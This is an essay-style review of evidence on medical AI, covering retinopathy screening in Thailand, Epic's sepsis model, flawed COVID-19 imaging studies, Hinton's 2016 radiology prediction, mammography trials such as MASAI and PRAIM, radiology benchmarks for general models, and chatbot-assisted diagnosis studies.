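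Rejecting poor photographs is sensible, but it can make a test score misleading. Suppose a system rejects one photograph in five and detects 97.5% of the disease in the rest, and that the disease is equally common in both groups. If the clinic sends the patients with rejected photographs home, the system will have detected only 78% of the disease. If the clinic refers them all to a specialist, it will miss few cases, but a fifth of its patients will have to make an extra trip, most of them unnecessarily.

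The existing service was imperfect too. Beede and colleagues report that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, although most felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present. A system that rejected some photographs could therefore still have improved the service for the other patients.

*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded from the Thai research that the technology "isn't working well in production yet". That fairly described the service in those clinics, but it did not mean that the system misread the photographs it accepted. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study in Thailand's national screening programme. The study was prospective, meaning that it recruited patients first and then recorded what happened. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate for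 sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some because their photographs were ungradable or their eyesight was poor.

The researchers finished screening these patients in March 2020, the month before Beede and colleagues published their paper, so the good result did not come from fixes Google made after the bad publicity. The system read photographs accurately in Thailand even though clinics there had trouble fitting it into their work. A specialist checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not show how patients would fare if a clinic relied on the system alone.

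### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that calculated every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at their own medical centre. It scored 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine eight people to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, Jercich reported in *Research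 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Picking one patient in five at random would have missed four-fifths of the sepsis cases, so the model was better than chance but far too weak to rely on.

Epic's definition of sepsis explains much of the gap. The company counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Such a model can score well by detecting signs that doctors are already worried, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed a problem. Singh's team instead used a clinical definition close to the government's, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

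Epic replied that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers all possible thresholds. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two groups differed over what counted as sepsis and when it began.

Later evidence supported the concern about the inputs. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the model did no better than chance when given only information from before patients had received tests or treatment.

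Michigan's result also came from only one site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model, so it could match Epic's best figure at one hospital and do slightly worse than chance at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a combined score of 0.65 from three studies covering more than 900,000 cases. Chance could explain very little of the variation between sites.

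Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the original scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and it was better at every site. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. The new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only warnings that came before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

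| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital has to test the model on its own patients because another hospital's threshold may not suit them. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

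The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because the model is unreliable in that situation. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all cases.

Doctors' behaviour still affects the score a little, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might have prompted those orders, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version arrived. The study did not measure whether the alerts prevented deaths. By August 2025, Epic said 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

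Other companies have had some success with the same problem. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that the Sepsis ImmunoScore had an AUC of 0.81 in external validation. None of the patients it rated as low risk died in hospital, compared with 18.2% of those it rated as very high risk.

### COVID-19 scans with leaked and mislabelled data

In 2020 researchers rushed to build programs that could recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, and many reported excellent results. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of that year. They examined in detail the 61 (62 in the published version) that were relevant and described their methods well enough. They judged that none of the programs was ready for use in hospitals.

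Much of the trouble came from public collections of images. Anyone could upload a scan to some of them and label it COVID-19, and researchers could not check the label. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, and the researchers did not always realise the patients were children. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a program could score highly by telling adults from children.

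Some collections were also made by combining existing ones and releasing them under a new name. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". A team could train a program on an X-ray in one collection and unknowingly test it on the same X-ray in another. One paper described a test as external validation although the test collection included both collections used for training.

Programs could learn the wrong patterns even from correctly labeled scans. Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from the front instead of from behind, so a program may learn to associate the angle with severe disease. Doctors also prefer to publish scans of unusual or severe cases, so training data taken from published papers can reflect the same selective reporting as success stories.

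Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A program could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

Better testing would have exposed many of these problems, but 47 of the 61 papers reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data. Roberts and colleagues rated 54 papers as having a high risk of bias, though this does not prove that every program was useless. They had already rejected 258 papers for poor documentation, including several from leading journals. Some of those programs may have worked, but a hospital looking for help during the pandemic could not have told which ones.

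A program's performance can also change within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two groups of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the group that had supplied its training data and 0.67 on the other, whose X-rays extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

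### How few studies used real clinics

These four cases became well known partly because someone checked them. In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined how often researchers did such checks by reviewing 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared image-reading AI with at least one expert. The abstracts described the AI as at least as good as the doctors in 61 studies and as not superior in only two.

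Only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, and six of those tested the AI in a working clinic. The typical study compared the AI with four experts, the same number as in the CheXNet paper. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Yet none of the 23 abstracts that declared the AI superior mentioned a need for prospective trials. Seven papers said their program was ready for clinical use, but only two of them had tested it in a working clinic.

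Nagendran and colleagues also found ten registered randomised trials, of which two had published results. In one, either an AI system or senior doctors assessed each of 350 children for cataracts at Chinese eye clinics. The system had been 98% accurate in an earlier non-randomised test but was 87% accurate in the trial, compared with 99% for the doctors. The accuracy of its advice on whether to operate fell from 93% to 71%. It was three times as fast as the doctors, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it.

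The other trial was a clear success. It tested a system that sounded an alarm when it detected a possible growth during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Among 1,058 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of those they examined with the system and 20% of those they examined without it. The doctors knew when the system was on and may have looked more carefully because of it, so the same researchers began another trial in which doctors would examine the comparison group with a sham system.

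## Radiology ten years after the prediction that AI would replace radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." The podcast Data Skeptic names the conference as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Hinton compared radiologists, whose jobs he said were about to disappear, to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. Randomised trials of image-reading AI were still rare in 2019.

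In the transcript in MRIquestions' *Is the Singularity Near*, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience. He added that it "might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already". Some later accounts, including The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, mention only the five years. The five-year deadline passed in 2021. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton* put the ten-year deadline at November 2026.

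The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and remembers that nobody on stage objected, although two other leading AI researchers were there. Gans found the argument compelling too. Deep learning had recently become very good at recognising what was in a picture, and a scan is a picture. But Hinton was predicting the future of a profession from results on one of its tasks. In a magazine interview that a reader posted on an AuntMinnie forum, he also pointed out that companies had already developed commercial systems for breast and heart imaging. American clinics, however, had been buying mammography software since 1998 without finding more cancers, so the existence of a product was weak evidence. Google's 2016 study of eye photographs and CheXNet, which appeared a year later, both measured accuracy on stored images.

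Hinton's remark combines three claims: that AI will read images better than radiologists, that hospitals will no longer need radiologists, and that medical schools and hospitals should stop training them. The first could be true even if the other two are false. Gans also distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his prescription, and considers only the prediction to be within Hinton's expertise.

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and a radiologist to interpret most images together. Image analysis alone is a fair reading of his prediction that deep learning would do better than radiologists. It does not fit his comparison of radiologists to a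 coyote already over the edge of a cliff, or his advice to stop training them, because both were about people's jobs.

### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

Breast screening is the best test of the first claim, because screening programmes examine large numbers of women and can find out later which of them had cancer. It also provides a strong comparison, since two radiologists read each mammogram in many European programmes, whereas the older American software had assisted only one.

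The largest randomised test so far is the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports its full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

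The first interim analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their reading workload fell by 44%, which implies about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, so a radiologist still looked at every woman's images. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

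Screening can find more cancers without improving, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Finding more of these raises the detection rate but exposes women to unnecessary surgery. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after one screening has missed them and before the next is due, often because the woman has noticed a lump. These cancers tend to grow faster and be more dangerous. Their number should fall if AI is catching harmful cancers earlier, but hardly change if its extra detections are mostly harmless.

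| MASAI results | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of the more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

In the MASAI trial, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI than with double reading, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not more than 20% worse than double reading, and the result narrowly met that standard. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes their statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Confirming a true reduction of 12% would take about 590,000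 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

The ecancer headline *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the findings. Gommers and colleagues reported the counts of aggressive and advanced cancers only descriptively, and even the difference between 59 and 43 could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the extra detections. With 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, sensitivity would have reached about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers could therefore still be harmless. Harmless cancers are less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for ductal carcinoma in situ, the abnormal cells that the older software had been best at finding, and because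 most of the additional cancers in the earlier analysis were of the kind screening is meant to catch, small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that radiologists using this software can do at least as well as two radiologists reading every mammogram, with far less work, but it did not test the software alone.

### PRAIM and later screening studies

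The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each examination, radiologists chose whether to open the images in a viewer with AI or in their usual software. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer.

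After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6%. They called back slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. Without adjustment, the difference in cancers found was smaller, 6.4 against 6.0, and the AI group had more callbacks, 44.5 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues had a good reason to adjust, since radiologists had used the AI viewer more often for mammograms that the software considered normal, and different pairs of radiologists had used it to different extents. They tested their method on a comparison in which AI could have had no effect, and found almost no difference. Still, the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. The team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the software.

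PRAIM helps explain why AI succeeded where the older software had failed. Vara's program displayed a warning only when a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the program rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings, accepted about half, and diagnosed cancer in 204 of the women. That is about 11 warnings per cancer, although the second reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway. The older software produced thousands of false marks per extra cancer, even by an optimistic estimate.

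More than half of the additional detections in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. This pattern is closer to the results for the older software than to those of MASAI. Without interval cancer figures, it is hard to know how much the women benefited.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 57% of mammograms that the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and callbacks 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had found only 20 cancers among nearly 155,000 women with normal tags. But the calculation leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

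Researchers in Spain then tested a similar arrangement prospectively in 31,301 women, as AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports. About two-thirds of examinations needed no human reading. The abstract reproduced by cancer.fr gives a 15.2% increase in cancers found and a 63.6% fall in radiologists' workload. Callbacks rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set. Of these studies, this one came closest to replacing radiologists, but it also led to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

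Other programmes have reported gains of different sizes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study and summarises earlier results from Stockholm and Denmark. *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a sponsored announcement in Times Higher Education, gives GEMINI's main figures.

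| Study | Cancers found with AI | Callbacks | Radiologists' reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (randomised) | 29% more | no significant rise | 44% lower |
| PRAIM, Germany | 18% more | 2.5% lower, could be chance | not measured against the comparison group |
| Spain | 15% more | 15% higher | 64% lower |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 10% more | not given in the announcement | potentially over 30% lower |
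| Denmark | 1 more per 1,000 women | 20.5% lower | 33.5% lower |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | 4% more | 4% lower | one radiologist plus AI instead of two |

All of these studies combined AI with radiologists. The best recent evidence comparing software directly with a single radiologist comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from England's health service. The system detected 54.1% of cancers at a specificity of 94.3%, while the first human reader detected 43.7% at a specificity of 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low because the study counted cancers found during 39 months of follow-up, including some that may have been invisible at screening. The researchers also ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care and found that its alert threshold needed resetting,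 as hospitals had found with Epic's sepsis model.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, estimates an average area under the curve of about 0.89 for AI working alone, though the figure in a new programme could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96. The review concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader, but that the evidence needed for it to replace the radiologist is lacking.

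For breast screening, Hinton's first claim looks largely right about the direction but somewhat early on the date. By 2026, software could outperform a single radiologist at finding cancer on stored mammograms from several English screening services. No comparable evidence existed for most other kinds of scan.

### General frontier models on medical images

Unlike the mammography programs, which do one job, general models such as Claude and Gemini will attempt to interpret any image a user uploads, and their scores have risen quickly. In September 2025, a laboratory at India's Ashoka University released the first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, while the best model diagnosed about 30%. Within three months, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a new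 Google model had reached 57%, above the 45% that trainee radiologists had scored.

The second version tested 16 models from around mid-2026 on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. But on the main measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

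The main measure takes confidence into account. A fully confident answer earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores 0. Suppose a model is always fully confident and gets 120 of the 200 cases right. It scores 1,200 minus 800, or 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses. The researchers found that several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less.

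In a hospital, a doctor can investigate a case when the software reports low confidence, but may act on a wrong answer reported with high confidence. The Decoder reports that the researchers accuse executives and investors of overstating what the models can do. According to the article, they trace claims that AI diagnoses better than 99% of doctors mostly to anecdotes and simulations.

*ABRA* (May 2026) tested reading an image separately from operating the software. When the researchers supplied the correct findings, most models completed at least 84% of the tasks that involved marking abnormalities in an image viewer. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, the best score was 25%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 98% to 3%. An agent could therefore open scans and fill in a report convincingly in a demonstration without being able to read the scans. The models did better at assigning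 standard breast-imaging categories, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 64% when it read the images itself.

*ClinEdge* (October 2026) collects unusual cases from real patients on which frontier models fail. Neither this collection nor RadLE's set of difficult cases shows how often a model would be right on an ordinary day's scans. *ClinEdge* also cites a 2026 comparison in which general models were worse at detecting wrist fractures in children than a conventional program trained for that task.

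These results show that general models can read some medical images, but they do not support letting one work unsupervised in a hospital. Companies have released newer models since these tests, and if scores have kept rising as fast as they did in RadLE's first few months, the results may already be out of date.

### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

The second claim, that radiologists would no longer be needed, has been wrong so far. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects figures for the United States. The number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer. RadBoard, a recruitment site, counted 7,469 advertised posts in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. In a survey by Medscape, a medical news company, average pay was $571,000 in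 2025, up 9% in a year.

Gans cites average radiologist pay of $520,000, probably for the year before, and says this was 48% higher than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that period, so the increase after inflation was closer to a tenth.

Some reports of shortages concern radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners and do not need a medical degree, rather than radiologists. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, write that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than they would expect for its size. This shortage suggests that demand for scans is high, but it is not evidence about whether software can do a radiologist's work.

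Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, puts diagnosis at about a third of radiologists' time. They also supervise examinations, decide how a scan should be done, discuss results with other doctors, and teach. Some perform procedures, such as guiding an instrument through a blood vessel. If AI halved the time spent on diagnosis, the total workload would fall by only a sixth. A 20% increase in scans would then return the workload to its original level if the other duties grew at the same rate.

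Quiroz-Gutierrez cites research in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that found a 25% rise in radiology caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and AI has helped to make scans faster and cheaper. A tool that saves time can therefore make radiologists busier. The Star reports that one tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. A hospital with a long waiting list can use that time to see more patients.

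Mousa points out that most of the available tools detect only a single condition on a single type of image, such as nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Companies have trouble building a tool for each rare disease because fewer labelled images are available.

This obstacle may be weakening. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own product, describes a single model that drafts whole radiology reports from the images, earlier scans and the patient's history. The developer also wrote the test, which has only 105 X-ray cases. In September 2026, Sina's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) announced that *Science* had published an "expert-level" general imaging system from China. The headline opens with "Hinton was wrong", but a system that reads many kinds of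 scan well would bring his first claim closer to true.

Payment rules and liability concerns also keep doctors involved. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician performs the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software working alone missed a cancer. Gans explains that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one software fault could harm many more patients at once than a careless radiologist could. These barriers would protect some jobs even if the software were better than the doctors, so the number of radiologists is a poor measure of how well AI reads images.

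### Whether training should have stopped

The third claim was the worst, and acting on it would have been risky even if the first had come true on time. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, and often for six or seven. If hospitals had stopped accepting trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped from about 2021. At roughly 1,000 trainees a year, the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists, and restarting the programmes would not have produced any for another five years. Training too many would also have been wasteful, but those doctors could have moved into other work as demand fell.

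Hospitals did not follow Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Gans. But a trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic in 2024 knew "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Kay Wu (2026) warns that trainees who always see the AI's answer may never learn to recognise its mistakes. Wu suggests that they interpret each image before seeing the AI's result. Experienced doctors may also lose skills. In a Polish observational study described by The Decoder, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI regularly, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

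### The argument that replacement is only delayed

Hinton's defenders can reasonably say that he was wrong only about the date. The New Republic reports that in 2023 he predicted deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings* summarises a later conversation in which he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five-year estimate gives 2031. A forecast is hard to test if its deadline keeps moving, but these dates are at least specific.

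The screening trials give this view some support. If software alone can safely read two-thirds of mammograms, a screening programme needs fewer hours of radiologists' time, whatever their other duties. In *AI Reads First*, Robin Blackstone (2026) argues that radiologists want AI to take over their paperwork even though the errors that hurt patients occur in reading images, and that "paperwork never missed a cancer". That is a good argument for using AI on images, but in the MASAI trial a radiologist still read every mammogram.

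Gans draws the opposite lesson from the past decade. Radiology seemed to be among the jobs most exposed to AI, so its survival should make people more confident that other jobs will survive too. But hospitals had only narrow systems for most of that decade, and the limits of those systems are weak evidence about what a general system could do. Herpfer, who is also reassuring about jobs, makes an exception for AI that can do all of a doctor's tasks.

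Trials in several countries would be better evidence that AI had begun to replace radiologists than rising accuracy scores, which would not be enough on their own. In these trials, no radiologist would read most of the images, and patients would do no worse. The trials would include CT and MRI scans, where a radiologist may have to look for hundreds of possible diseases. Insurers would also have to start paying for readings without a doctor's signature. The clearest sign in the job market would be a fall in vacancies, pay and training places while the number of scans kept growing.

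One such trial began in England in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Thirty screening sites will test whether software can replace the second radiologist (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). If it can, the programme will need far fewer human readings. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*Real potential but not a quick fix*).

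## Chatbots that found a missed diagnosis, and the trials that followed, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots reached patients directly, whereas a hospital can test radiology software before any patient depends on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by September 2023 websites in several countries were carrying the story of a boy whose mother had used ChatGPT to find a diagnosis that 17 doctors had missed.

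### The boy with tethered cord syndrome

The story comes from TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain*, which Epocrates dates to 11 September 2023. Alex was four when his pain began during the COVID-19 lockdown. Over the next three years his mother, Courtney, took him to 17 doctors. The people she consulted mostly looked at the part of the problem in their own field. A dentist suspected he was grinding his teeth, an orthodontist found that his palate was too small, and a neurologist diagnosed migraine.

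Courtney then typed the notes from Alex's MRI scans into ChatGPT line by line and added that he would not sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue attaches to the spinal cord and stretches it. She joined a Facebook group for families of children with the condition, thought their stories sounded like Alex's, and booked an appointment with a new neurosurgeon. The neurosurgeon looked at his MRI images, showed Courtney where the cord was tethered, and later operated.

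This is a better success story than that of the leukaemia patient in Tokyo, whose doctors said they would have reached the same answer without Watson. Here, ChatGPT suggested the diagnosis before any doctor did, and a specialist confirmed it. The case shows that a chatbot can find a diagnosis that doctors have missed.

Some retellings went further. Medindia's headline, *What 17 Doctors Failed to Diagnose, ChatGPT's AI Diagnosed in Minutes*, includes a time that is not in the original article, where Courtney describes spending the night at her computer. The Decoder's headline, *ChatGPT accurately diagnoses child's chronic pain after 17 doctors fail*, omits the neurosurgeon, who recognised the condition as soon as she saw the images. The earlier failure may therefore have been mainly one of referral. ChatGPT gave Courtney the name of a condition, which led her to the right specialist. That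 helped the family greatly, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot diagnoses better than doctors.

Some parents must have typed in their child's notes and received a convincing wrong answer, which may have lost them months and led to unnecessary tests. Others must have learned nothing new. We have no count of either group, and neither makes the news. About 40 million American adults a day were seeking health advice from OpenAI's chatbot in early 2026, according to company figures quoted in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. With that many users, even very rare successes would produce a new story every week.

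*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often a language model can find the diagnosis in cases like Alex's. The researchers used the records of 113 patients at two Chinese hospitals who had made several visits before anyone suspected the rare disease they turned out to have. They gave the notes from each visit, in order, to RaDaR, an open model they had trained on accounts of rare diseases, and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses.

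RaDaR listed the right disease before the doctors suspected it in 61% of patients, listed it at the same visit in another 26%, and missed it in 13%. One patient had lived for 16 years with an overgrowth of fatty tissue on one side of the body. RaDaR identified the cause from the notes of the first visit, and the doctors considered it at the fourth, several months later. But RaDaR's average lead over the doctors was 1.9 months, and the lead exceeded three months in only 13 of the 113 patients.

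However, every patient in this group had a rare disease, so the study cannot show how often the same list would lead to a scan and a genetic test for someone with an ordinary backache.

Stories like Alex's conflate three questions: how well a model does by itself on a written case, whether doctors do better with its help, and whether patients end up better off. The answers so far are quite different from one another.

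### Models working alone on written cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and compared it with 21 practising doctors. The doctors correctly diagnosed 20% of the cases they attempted, while MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, correctly diagnosed 80%, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration.

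The test was more realistic than an exam because the doctor or the AI started with only two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to stop. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", held the full case file and released only the findings they asked for. If they ordered a test that the journal had not reported, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result. A third model marked the final diagnosis, and a check by doctors suggested that its marking was, if anything, slightly too strict.

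MAI-DxO makes one model play five members of a medical team. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, another argues against the leading diagnosis, another objects to expensive tests and the last checks for errors. This arrangement saved money more than it improved accuracy. Without it, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases but ordered $7,850 of tests per case. One version of MAI-DxO solved 79.9% for about $2,400 per case, less than the $2,963 the doctors spent.

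The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive, so they do not represent ordinary medical practice. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the series as diagnostic puzzles that end in a confirmed answer. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms.

The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, but in practice many of these patients would have seen a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, medical websites and chatbots because the published answers are online, but doctors can normally look things up. The finding that AI was four times as accurate as doctors therefore applies to generalists working from memory on difficult cases,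 many of them outside their field. Even so, the best of the 21 solved only 41%, and a textbook probably would not have closed the whole gap.

Memorised answers probably do not explain the result either. Microsoft's team held back the 56 most recent cases until the design was final, and the journal had published most of them after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on the 56 cases as on the rest.

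In later studies, models also did well alone, but their scores depended heavily on the material. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave GPT-5 two sets of questions about skin disease. It correctly answered 93% of the multiple-choice questions and 77% of the open questions, which were drawn from recent case reports. Having to write an answer instead of choosing one probably explains part of the drop. RaDaR put the right disease among its top five in 84% of cases at one outside hospital and 48% at another, a spread reminiscent of the chest X-ray and sepsis programs.

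*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine found that the models beat their human comparators in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies tested models that are now old, so the proportion has probably risen.

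### Doctors working with a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that doctors using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through up to six written cases in an hour, either with their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, or with those resources and GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final answer and the next steps.

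The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small, useful one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

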